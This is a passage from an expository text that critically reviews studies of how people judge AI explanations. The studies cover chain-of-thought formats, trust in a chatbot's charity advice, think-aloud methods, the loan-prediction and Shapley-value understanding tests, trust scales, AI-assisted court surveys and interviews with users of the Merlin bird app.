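The explanations in that experiment were photographs and short lists. Chatbots now often write out a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that lead to an answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six ways of presenting such reasoning on problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering. They used the language model GPT-5 to generate all the texts and kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six formats. They then inserted one mistake into some of the texts and asked 50 people, recruited in university classes, to find it or say there was none.

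These are the results for the three formats that participants liked best. "Plan-and-Solve" states a plan and then carries it out, and "Least-to-Most" divides the problem into smaller questions. A false alarm means that someone reported an error in a correct text.

| Format | Overall preference | False alarms | Located the inserted error | Would rely on it (1 to 5) | Easy to understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
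| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats even though plain reasoning helps them more. The figures support only a weaker version of this claim. Of the 50 participants, 13 preferred Plan-and-Solve and 11 preferred the plain chain of thought. Participants also gave the plain format, which had the best results, the highest ratings for reliance and ease of understanding. They favored other formats only in the overall vote and some of the more specific votes. For example, 16 people chose Least-to-Most as the best format for critical evaluation, although it had the highest false-alarm rate of the six.

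The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and many of those texts contained an error. The reported percentages match two false alarms in 26 judgments for the plain format and five in 26 for Plan-and-Solve. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could carry over what they had learned from one text to the next. Randomising the order spreads this effect across the formats but does not remove it.

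A larger experiment found a wide gap between ratings and behaviour in conversations with a chatbot. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers had promised to carry out the winner's decision. They randomly assigned people to discuss the choice with ChatGPT, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. The preregistered study had 572 participants, including those who served as human advisers.

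People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.64 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale) and found its advice more convincing. The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as they did and justified its recommendations more often. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences were not significant.

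The experiment can't show whether the extra trust affects behaviour, because the chatbot and the human advisers gave nearly the same advice. When they named a sum, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. Someone who trusts one adviser more will not act differently if both recommend the same amount. Testing the effect of trust would require the chatbot and the human to recommend different amounts. The experiment also doesn't rule out a moderate effect of having an adviser at all. The reported statistics imply that talking to the chatbot could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raised it by about £1.

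There is no correct amount to give to charity, so Maier and colleagues measured behaviour but could not measure decision quality. The meal experiment measured both, and people made worse decisions with the higher-rated format whenever the AI was wrong.

### Eleven people thinking aloud

To find out why ratings and performance had diverged, Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people in a laboratory to think aloud while they did the decision task with both kinds of explanation. The researchers recorded the participants' voices and screens, interviewed them at the end, and sorted the transcripts into themes.

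The comments showed why participants reacted as they did, which the online ratings could not. One participant took the four photographs as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up". Another was impressed by the ingredient lists, reasoning that an AI that could recognise steak probably knew more about its fat content than the participant did. Participants forgave mistakes when they could see how the AI had gone wrong, but became more suspicious when it got a dessert wrong after recognising similar ones.

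Eight of the 11 think-aloud participants preferred the examples, and 9 said they trusted them more. This was surprising because they had done the decision task, in which the online participants had favoured ingredient lists. Their responses were more like those of the people who had guessed the AI's answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them and reason harder, as the guessing task had. They compare thinking aloud to "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept an answer, such as by asking for their own judgment first.

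If they are right, think-aloud studies are a seriously flawed way to learn how people normally use explanations. But the 11 participants differed from the online group in several other ways.

If 37% of such people preferred examples, as in the online decision task, eight or more out of eleven would do so only about 2% of the time, so the small sample is not enough to explain the result. The small sample does make the size of the shift very uncertain, since eight out of eleven is compatible with a true share from 39% to 94%.

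The difference in recruitment is a more serious problem. The online participants were crowd workers from across the United States. The laboratory participants came from mailing lists, were aged 23 to 29, and were mostly graduate students in fields such as design and biomedical engineering. People with that training may be more likely to treat four similar cases as evidence, whether or not they are thinking aloud. They were also observed in a laboratory, which might make anyone more careful. The researchers had no similar group do the task silently in the same room, so they could not separate the effect of thinking aloud from the effects of who took part and where.

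One observation by Buçinca and colleagues also fits poorly with the idea that thinking aloud made participants reason harder. Many participants said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when examples accompanied them. Some did not notice that the main photograph showed a different food from the other four, and others thought it was close enough. In the online experiment, examples had helped people overrule the AI. If speaking had made the laboratory group examine the explanations more closely, that group should have done at least as well. Buçinca and colleagues did not report accuracy for the 11 laboratory participants, so it is hard to say how large this discrepancy was.

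### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether talking changes thinking. The most influential answer comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, who distinguished three levels of verbal report:

- **Level 1** is saying thoughts that are already in words, such as the intermediate results of a sum.
- **Level 2** is putting something into words that was in mind in another form, such as an image. This may slow people down but should not give them anything new to think about.
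- **Level 3** requires additional thinking before speaking. People may have to pick out certain thoughts, as when a driver reports every hazard on the road, or work out reasons for what they are doing.

According to this theory, speaking changes the course of thought only at Level 3, because someone who has to give a reason must find one and may not have had one in mind until then.

*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) describes how to keep people at the first two levels. The researcher tells participants to concentrate on the task and voice whatever passes through their minds, without describing or explaining it to anyone. Participants practise on simple problems first, because many people, especially students, are used to explaining themselves. A person multiplying 24 by 36 might say "carry the 2", then "one forty four", and later "seven twenty". A listener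 who did not know the problem could hardly follow this. People who explain their thinking to someone else speak more coherently, but they also tend to adopt more orderly methods that are easier to describe, and their performance often improves.

Real think-aloud speech is disjointed, which is also a reason for caution about replacing participants with chatbots. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared 630 remarks by ten students working on chemistry problems with remarks that GPT-4.1, an older model, generated in the role of a novice. The generated remarks were longer and much more coherent. Where one student had said only "Two atoms", the model produced a full solution with its steps in order. The model also overestimated how often the students would get the next step right. A researcher who used such text to study how people read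 explanations would probably underestimate their confusion.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled the results of 94 studies to test the distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, report that 47 of these studies compared people who simply voiced their thoughts with people who worked silently. On average, voicing thoughts made people slower but did not otherwise change how well they did. In another 27 studies, people also gave explanations, and their performance did change. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a later review, describes the change as an improvement.

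These are averages, and the effect may depend on the task. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty in which people who thought aloud solved fewer spatial problems than people who worked silently, but did equally well on verbal ones. They also describe research in which putting a face into words made people worse at recognising it afterwards. Comparing photographs of food is partly a visual task, so speaking might hinder it. In Hertzum and Holmegaard's own experiment, 32 people played a code-breaking game, and the effects of thinking aloud on success and speed varied with how the researchers interrupted them.

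*Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether speaking makes people reason harder. It used ten trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. One asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. The researchers randomly assigned 99 people on a university campus to answer either while thinking aloud or without doing so, a comparison the meal study lacked. Both groups worked in front of a researcher.

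Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how many questions people answered correctly or how often they fell for the trick. If thinking aloud generally made people more reflective, it should have helped with questions like these. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. It also gave people no AI advice they could accept to save effort.

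In Byrd and colleagues' recordings, about 20% of the correct answers came without any audible reconsideration or reasoning, and about 28% of the tempting wrong answers came after some. Researchers who have only the answers to such a test usually take a correct one as a sign of reflection and the tempting wrong one as a sign that there was none. Think-aloud recordings could also show whether a person who accepts an AI's bad advice examined the explanation and was persuaded by it or never looked at it.

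Another recent result seems to support the idea that speaking helps. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who more often articulated their thinking to an AI assistant did better afterwards without it, even after allowing for how well they had done with its help. But the researchers only observed how often people did this, without assigning anyone to do it, so people who would have done well anyway may have shared their thinking more. Telling an assistant what one is thinking is also closer to explaining than to the talking to oneself that Ericsson and Simon had in mind.

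It therefore matters whether the 11 people in the meal study were explaining their thoughts or only voicing them. Buçinca and colleagues asked them to verbalise their thoughts and do not mention giving them any practice problems. Some of the remarks they quote sound like explanations. One participant, looking at a cake, noted that the AI had listed nuts and cream cheese and that nuts and dairy are high in fat, "so I agree with that". If most of the group talked like this, speaking may well have made them think more about the AI's explanations. If they were only voicing thoughts they would have had anyway, the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect a change, and the difference in preferences more likely came from the participants themselves or the setting.

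Researchers could test whether thinking aloud changed how people used these explanations by recruiting people from one source and randomly assigning them to decide about the meals in silence, to voice their thoughts after some practice, or to explain each decision. They would need to record each group's preferences and how often it followed the AI when the AI was wrong. Until someone does this, the claim that thinking aloud made a difference is a reasonable hypothesis based on 11 people.

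## Self-rated understanding compared with tested understanding

In the meal experiment, ratings of trust were a poor guide to how well people decided. Ratings of understanding can mislead in a similar way, because people often think they understand things better than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood mechanical devices and natural phenomena such as tides. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain how these things worked, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as how to bake a cake. One likely reason is that people who can name a system's parts tend to assume they know how the parts work together.

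In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of an AI's individual predictions lead people to overestimate how well they understand the AI as a whole.

### A spreadsheet of loan requests

Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with details of each borrower and an AI's estimate of the risk of default. The AI was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It used seven columns of the table, including credit history and number of dependents. Each column had two to four possible values, so the AI could distinguish at most 384 kinds of borrower.

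The explanations were Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here, each of the seven columns received a share of the difference between the average risk, 32%, and the AI's prediction for one borrower. Cells were red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it, and pointing at a cell showed the exact figure. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also sort the table, draw a new sample of requests, or enter an imaginary borrower to see the AI's prediction.

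Each Shapley value describes one borrower, and it can be hard to work out a general rule from several of them. Suppose an AI gives everyone a risk of 20% except self-employed people in rural areas, who get 80%. A self-employed rural borrower's risk is then 60 points higher than that of an employee in a city. The Shapley method divides those points between the two features by averaging what each one adds over the possible orders of adding them. Self-employment adds nothing if it comes first and 60 points if it comes after the rural address, so its Shapley value is 30. Someone who sees "+30" beside "self-employed" might expect a self-employed person in a city to have a risk of 50%, but the AI would predict 20%.

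### Rating, testing and rating again

Chromik and colleagues studied 40 people from a university mailing list, whom a moderator guided by video call, and 107 crowd workers, who took part online on their own. Participants repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7, and the researchers explained three of the levels in advance. A 1 meant participants thought they could name the features the AI uses and what it predicts. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features matter more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they understood the effect of each value and how the features interact.

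The online group first spent about five minutes with the predictions alone and rated their own understanding. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes and rated their understanding. Next, they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the AI made its predictions and rated their understanding again.

Participants then took an eight-question test. In six questions, they saw a borrower and chose which of five ranges, such as 0–20%, contained the AI's prediction. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. They gave another rating after the test and a last one after seeing their score, the AI's answers and the explanation for each one.

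| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | Moderated (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the AI | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The average rating fell between the exploration and the end, by 0.87 points in the moderated group and 1.11 in the online group. Both are large drops, of about 0.8 standard deviations. Ratings fell for 63% of moderated participants and 72% of online participants.

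The test scores were low. Moderated participants answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and online participants 2.66. Random guessing would average 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.87. Participants had therefore learned something, but it raised their average scores by less than one correct answer.

A researcher who stopped after the exploration would have reported that explanations raised the online participants' understanding from 4.33 to 4.75. Even as a rise in perceived understanding, this is hard to interpret, because everyone saw the explanations second and had spent more time with the table by then. At the last step, participants received more information about the AI, so their actual understanding probably improved while their ratings fell. One moderated participant said that the procedure helped "to learn from mistakes and expose my misconceptions".

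The results fit the illusion of explanatory depth better in the moderated group than in the online group. The moderated participants became less confident when they tried to explain something, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had, but the online participants' ratings barely changed until they saw their scores. A poor score on a hard test might lower anyone's self-rating, whether or not it had been too high. The test may also have required more knowledge than participants had claimed. A participant who chose 4 claimed to know which features mattered most, and could be right about that but still pick the wrong risk range. Asking participants how many of the eight questions they expected to get right would have measured overconfidence directly.

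Chromik and colleagues suggest that the online participants relied on quick impressions and did not notice the gaps in their understanding. The online participants spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group, and were more confident in their answers even though their errors were larger. But the researchers recruited the two groups from different places and did not assign people at random, so the moderator may not be the reason for the difference.

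### From single cases to general rules

The researchers randomly chose six of the moderated participants to think aloud. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. They scanned the colours for a pattern, and most then focused on cells that broke it. One participant said that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then drew a few more samples and found a borrower who contradicted this. Participants often copied such a borrower into the tool for imaginary cases and changed one value at a time, which is a sensible way to look for interactions.

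Participants had more trouble interpreting unusual cases, and some said they couldn't tell when to generalise from one and when to treat it as an exception. When an effect surprised them, they sometimes remembered it as a short rule based on a few features. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk and overlooked the effect of another feature, such as gender. Some also assumed that effects ran in one direction. If two dependents raised the risk, they expected one to raise it less. When the AI broke this pattern, they called it illogical instead of revising their rule.

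These comments offer a plausible reason for the low scores, since a rule based on two or three memorable borrowers would fail on many others. Six people are too few to show how common such rules are, and nobody recorded the thoughts of the online participants, whose ratings fell the most.

### What a questionnaire can measure

The loan study used a single question about understanding. Researchers more often use a scale, a set of statements whose ratings they average, so that one badly worded statement affects the result less. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) describes how a widely used trust scale was built. The researchers collected words related to trust and distrust, had people rate and compare them, and grouped similar words to produce twelve statements, including "The system is dependable". The explanation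 satisfaction scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) includes the statement "From the explanation, I understand how the algorithm works". Researchers can replace "algorithm" with "software" or "tool".

Before relying on a scale, researchers check whether its items give consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If *k* is the number of items and *r* the average correlation between them, its standardised form is:

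alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For a self-rating scale with eight items and an average correlation of 0.5 between items, Cronbach's alpha is 4 / 4.5, or 0.89. Researchers commonly accept 0.7 or more. A high alpha means that the items vary together, but it doesn't establish what they measure. If every participant overrated their understanding by two points on every item, the correlations would stay the same, so alpha would still be 0.89 even though every score was too high.

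Researchers can also check a scale's validity by asking experts whether its items cover the concept, or by testing whether its scores differ from those on scales for other concepts. The second check often shows that scores for different concepts are closely related. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a pilot study, reported a correlation of 0.78 between ratings of how fair a decision process was and how trustworthy the decision-maker was. Respondents may have been expressing one general impression in both ratings. People who knew more about AI also gave higher trustworthiness ratings, so a high average can partly reflect how much the respondents knew about AI.

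The most relevant check on a scale of perceived understanding is whether people with high scores do better on a test, but the test needs checking too. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 crowd workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. Some participants saw random feature weights, which the researchers called a "placebo explanation". On one version of the data, these people still chose the better model 60% of the time, probably because they picked the model with the smaller error on the screen, which was the right choice in six of the ten questions. People who saw Shapley-based explanations scored about 70%. The explanations seem to have added only about 9 points over the placebo, although the score was about 20 points above chance.

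Dinu and colleagues then used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each person's ability and how easy each question was, as examiners do for some school tests. Some questions were so much easier than others that this difference mattered more than almost anything else the team measured. The scores in the loan study might also have been quite different with another set of eight questions.

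### When perceived understanding matters

Researchers sometimes need to know how well people think they understand a system, because that belief can affect whether they accept, use or contest it. A patient who finds a diagnostic tool baffling may refuse to use it, even if she could pass a test on it. A borrower who thinks he understands why a bank rejected him may not challenge the decision, even if he has misread the reason. Asking people is the most direct way to learn what they believe about their understanding.

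Perceptions matter particularly to courts. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite earlier research showing that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. In two experiments of their own, ordinary people saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. A test of how well people could predict the AI judge would not have measured perceived fairness.

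### Imagining an unfavourable court ruling

Researchers often study such perceptions with vignette surveys, which describe a case and ask people how they would react. Researchers can show hundreds of people the same case and vary one detail, which would be difficult and often unethical in a real court.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group read no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

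| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The increase in cognitive trust is large given how short the text was, though people who received an explanation were still more inclined to appeal than not. The ResponseSource release does not mention random assignment, which the causal conclusion depends on.

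Even with random assignment, the study could not show whether the added trust was deserved. Participants rated how reliable the process seemed, but the reported results do not include how often the AI or the court was right. An explanation that made a bad recommendation sound reasonable could have produced the same ratings.

Fewer appeals could be good or bad, depending on which rulings people appeal, and the average intention to appeal doesn't show which. Suppose 100 people lose AI-assisted cases and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 40 people appeal correct rulings and 10 appeal wrong ones. With explanations, only 30 people appeal. If 24 appeal correct rulings and 6 appeal wrong ones, four more mistakes go unchallenged. If 14 appeal correct rulings and 16 appeal wrong ones, the explanations have helped people recognise mistakes.

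The difference matters because appeals are one way for courts to find their mistakes. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine why litigants should be able to contest AI that assists judges, and the reasons include correcting errors and respecting litigants' dignity. Even explanations that seemed respectful would make errors harder to correct if they discouraged justified appeals.

According to ResponseSource, a feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This suggests people may have valued the court's effort to explain more than what they learned about the AI. The percentage should be treated with caution because people who are generally pleased with a process tend to rate both respect and trust highly. As in the Airbnb study, researchers could use a placebo, here a polite text of the same length with no information about the AI.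 If the placebo raised trust as much as the explanation did, understanding could not be the reason. To find out whether the trust was deserved, researchers would also need to vary whether the AI's recommendation was sound and see whether explanations reduced appeals only when it was.

Participants in the Dublin study all imagined losing a case, whereas Pfeuffer's scenario experiment with 929 people varied whether an AI's decision about sharing out resources was favourable and how transparent the system was. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust and perceived fairness. People who actually lose a case, with money or custody of a child at stake, may react more strongly to the result and care less about the explanation than people who imagine losing for a few minutes.

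Researchers can survey real litigants. *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges* (2024) asked 483 people at court hearings about fairness and their trust in judges, though not about AI. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the British justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. Such a study could record who appealed and which appeals succeeded, as well as how people felt about the ruling.

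## Interviews with people who use a bird identification app

People in the Dublin court survey could answer only the questions the researchers had written. An interviewer can ask what someone wants an explanation for and follow up on surprising answers. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The interviews took place in July and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Most earlier research on what users want from explanations concerned hypothetical or prototype systems, but Merlin already had more than a million downloads.

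### Choosing the 20

The researchers advertised a short survey on Twitter and in online groups for birders, conservationists and members of their university. From the replies, they picked people who differed as much as possible in what they knew about birds and about AI, a method called purposive sampling.

| | Little knowledge of AI | Some knowledge of AI | Works with or studies AI |
|---|---|---|---|
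| Beginner or no knowledge of birds | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Knows most local birds | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Long experience or a job with birds | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the participants did not know that Merlin used AI, while others could guess how its developers had trained it. A random sample of 20 Merlin users might have included nobody from the right-hand column. With so much variety, however, each cell holds very few people, which makes it hard to tell a group's view from one person's.

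All 20 interviewees were active users, and 19 opened the app at least once a week. People who had tried Merlin and given up on it might have wanted different explanations.

### The questions and the mock-ups

The interviews were semi-structured, took place by video call and lasted about an hour. The interviewer began by asking participants how and why they used Merlin and what they lost when it was wrong. The interviewer then asked what they would like to know about the AI, first as an open question and then with a list of ten categories of question, such as why it had given one answer and not another.

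In the last part, participants saw three photographs with Merlin's real identifications. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder might also make (calling a marsh wren a house wren), and one was a mistake that no person would make. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they invented the explanations and told participants this. They showed four kinds of explanation in random order and asked participants what they liked, disliked and would change about each.

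| Mock-up | What it showed | Common reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Red over the regions the AI supposedly treated as evidence | Intuitive to some, but ten people found it too coarse |
| Examples | Similar photographs the AI had supposedly seen | Easy to understand, but silent on which features mattered |
| Concepts | Features such as "long beak", with numbers for and against | Close to how birders teach, but the features were too general and the numbers confusing |
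| Prototypes | Boxes around parts of the bird, each matched to a similar part in another photograph | The favourite of 14 people, though some found it cluttered |

These reactions are a reason to build and test prototype explanations, but they don't show that prototypes would help anyone catch a misidentification. In the meal experiment, the format most people preferred when making their own decisions was the worse one for catching the AI's mistakes. A mock-up can also be tidier than anything a real method would produce. Two participants who knew the field asked whether such explanations would reflect how Merlin worked.

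### What people wanted explanations for

Seven participants said they would use explanations to decide when to believe Merlin's identifications, which is the purpose developers usually have in mind. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds without the app. One of them pointed out that birders normally learn which features to look for from a mentor, and that not everyone has access to one.

Four participants wanted to know how to give Merlin better photographs or recordings. One was unimpressed by the heat maps and asked, "Does it make you take a different photo?" Three others, all of whom worked with or studied AI, wanted to send corrections to the developers. One of these three suggested letting users tap a region that the AI had mistaken for part of the bird.

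Participants described most of these ideas while looking at a mock-up, which may have prompted some of them. But they had already asked for practical help before seeing any mock-ups. For example, eight wanted Merlin to show its confidence, and one wanted it to mark which seconds of a recording contained which bird.

### From a remark to a theme

Kim and colleagues first labelled interview passages by their plain meaning, then looked for broader ideas that connected several labels. For example, Participant 20 said it would help to "adjust human behavior to get the right answer out of the robot", a remark that would fit well under their label "learn how to take better pictures/audio recordings for the AI". Participants also wanted to know what the AI was bad at and where its errors came from. The researchers grouped these wishes under one theme, a desire for better collaboration between people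 and AI.

Two researchers drafted the labels from five transcripts. The whole team revised them over several meetings and removed themes that overlapped. One person then applied the final list to all 20 interviews.

Grouping the label under the theme of collaboration takes far more interpretation than labelling the remark. The researchers had not set out to study collaboration, and chose the word because it seemed to fit best. Someone who wants to get the right answer out of a robot could equally be describing a tool, as a photographer might describe learning what light suits a camera. The choice of theme matters because a designer who reads about collaboration may build explanations into the app, while one who reads about learning to operate a tool may write a page of photography tips.

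### Whether coders should agree

Some researchers would want evidence that a second person would apply the labels in the same way. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two coders each apply a label to 20 of the same 100 passages and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

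Kim and colleagues deliberately did not calculate agreement between readers. They cite McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, who found agreement statistics in only 16 of 179 interview papers from two leading conferences (*Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, 2019). When labels are just a step towards an interpretation, they argue, differences between readers can be valuable, and aiming for agreement may make researchers less sensitive to nuance.

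However, one reason McDonald and colleagues give for calculating agreement between coders is that a finding depends on how often a topic came up. Kim and colleagues report that more people wanted to learn from explanations than to use them for judging trust, and that comparison depends on one person's labelling. A second coder could have checked the labels for the four uses in a few transcripts without having to agree on anything as broad as collaboration.

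The dispute continues in *Performing Rigor* (McDonald and Seberger, 2026), which analysed 919 publications that cite the 2019 article and found that researchers often combine a commitment to interpretation with the expectations of measurement. McDonald and Seberger criticise "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" and would prefer researchers to show how they arrived at their understanding.

### How many interviews are enough

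Many researchers stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which new interviews add no new themes. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022), a review of 23 articles, found that studies based on real interviews typically reached this point after 9 to 17 interviews. Most of these studies had fairly similar participants and narrow aims. In *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi examined 25 interviews. Nine were enough to identify the range of issues, but they needed 16 to 24 to reach "meaning saturation", the point at which researchers fully understand those issues.

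In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object to such guidance for thematic analysis. If themes come partly from the researcher's interpretation, rereading the interviews can always add another theme, even when the interviews have become repetitive.

The Merlin study does not claim saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new ideas. The usual numbers of interviews for reaching it would be a poor guide here, because the participants were chosen to be so different from one another. The idea of sending corrections to developers came only from the group of five who worked with or studied AI, and fifty more interviews with other users might never have produced it.

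For a random sample there is a simple way to see what a given number of interviews can find. If a share *q* of users holds a view and would mention it, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Twenty interviews are a reasonably good way to find out that a view exists. The chance that at least one of the 20 interviewees holds a given view is 88% if one user in ten holds it, and 64% if one in twenty does.

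Interviews are much better at showing that a view exists than at showing how common it is. Fourteen of 20 participants is 70%, but even in a random sample this would be compatible with a true share from 46% to 88%. The Merlin sample was not random, which can distort the figures far more. Three of the 20 participants, or 15%, wanted to send corrections, and all three were among the five AI specialists. If specialists made up 1% of Merlin's users, and three in five of them but no one else wanted to send corrections, the true share would be 0.6%.

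A participant's silence about learning is also hard to interpret, because in an open conversation they may have been talking about something else. Even the figure of 14 is approximate, because Kim and colleagues report that another participant, who is not on their list, said explanations would speed up learning.

### Twelve kinds of information and sixty actions

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Julia Kim and Riedl (2026) went beyond listing uses and tried to link each kind of information to what people would do with it. (Sunnie Kim led the Merlin study.) They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers for an average of 72 minutes. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined using one to place students in computer science courses. Each group saw a static picture of a realistic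 interface and described what they expected its buttons to do.

The resulting catalogue lists 12 categories of information and 60 actions. The information includes the data behind a recommendation, what other users thought of it, and how to get help. Thirteen actions take place inside the system, such as correcting an error, and 17 take place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the AI's answer with other knowledge or trusting it more.

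Unlike the Merlin team, Mansi and colleagues calculated how closely their coders agreed. The second coder labelled 160 of the 737 passages again, and kappa was about 0.84. The two coders had written the labels together and revised them until they agreed, so it is less certain that an outsider would have applied them the same way. Kappa also measures only how consistently coders label what doctors say, not whether doctors would do what they say.

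The same caution applies to the counts of actions. Mansi and colleagues report 2,190 mental actions, compared with 200 inside the system and 270 outside it, and conclude that research has neglected mental actions. But they counted labels from sessions in which 14 people thought aloud in front of a picture. People in such a session will voice many thoughts, but they won't carry out outside actions such as making a phone call.

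The catalogue is more useful as a source of predictions. Mansi and colleagues suggest that developers state which action they expect users to take in response to a piece of information, and then check whether users take it. Their example is a system that helps child-welfare workers decide which cases to investigate. Developers might expect a risk score to change workers' decisions, but find that workers mainly need to discuss the case with a colleague.

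Some of the links are too vague to test. "Recognize potential choices" appears under most of the categories, and almost anything a doctor did next would fit it. A testable prediction needs a comparison and a possible result that would contradict it. One doctor said that a third-year resident's rejection of the AI's advice would carry different weight from a pain specialist's. Researchers could show doctors the same recommended dose, randomly vary which of the two colleagues had rejected it, and record whether the doctors changed the dose. They would also have to vary whether the recommended dose was right.

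The catalogue also implies that information about what the developers assumed about users should have little effect, because it lists no actions inside the system for that information. If adding a page of it led many doctors to correct data or ask for support, that part of the catalogue would be wrong.

### Saying and doing

The main weakness of both studies is that people were predicting their own behaviour. The Merlin users had looked briefly at each mock-up, which showed photographs they had not taken, and had never used one to identify a bird. The doctors and teachers were working with an imaginary patient or student.

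The Merlin interviews give a reason to doubt that people who say they are curious about an AI will seek out explanations of it. For every question on a list about the AI, most or all participants said they were curious or already had a good idea of the answer. But when asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten said they would not go far out of their way, although several would read something if it was easy to find. The list alone would have suggested a large demand for technical explanations. Three participants also seemed to become more curious during the interview, so their answers may overstate how much they would care when out looking for birds.

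In a second paper based on the same interviews, *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), most participants described Merlin as trustworthy, but many said they checked individual answers before accepting them. They compared their photograph with the reference pictures, looked for a bird they had only heard, or asked other birders. One participant never added a bird to their records based only on Merlin's sound identification. Some beginners said they could not check its answers.

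However, both sides of this comparison are self-reports, and nobody watched participants check anything. People may remember the times they were careful more readily than the times they only glanced at the screen.

Accounts of what people have already done are usually better evidence than predictions of what they would do. One participant described choosing clear side views of birds for Merlin and raising the contrast when the light was poor. Two had altered their inputs, for example by trimming a recording or removing the location, to see how the answer changed. These people were already trying to get better results from the app, so it is more believable that they would use explanations to do so. More participants wanted to learn from explanations, but there is less evidence of past behaviour in the study to support this.

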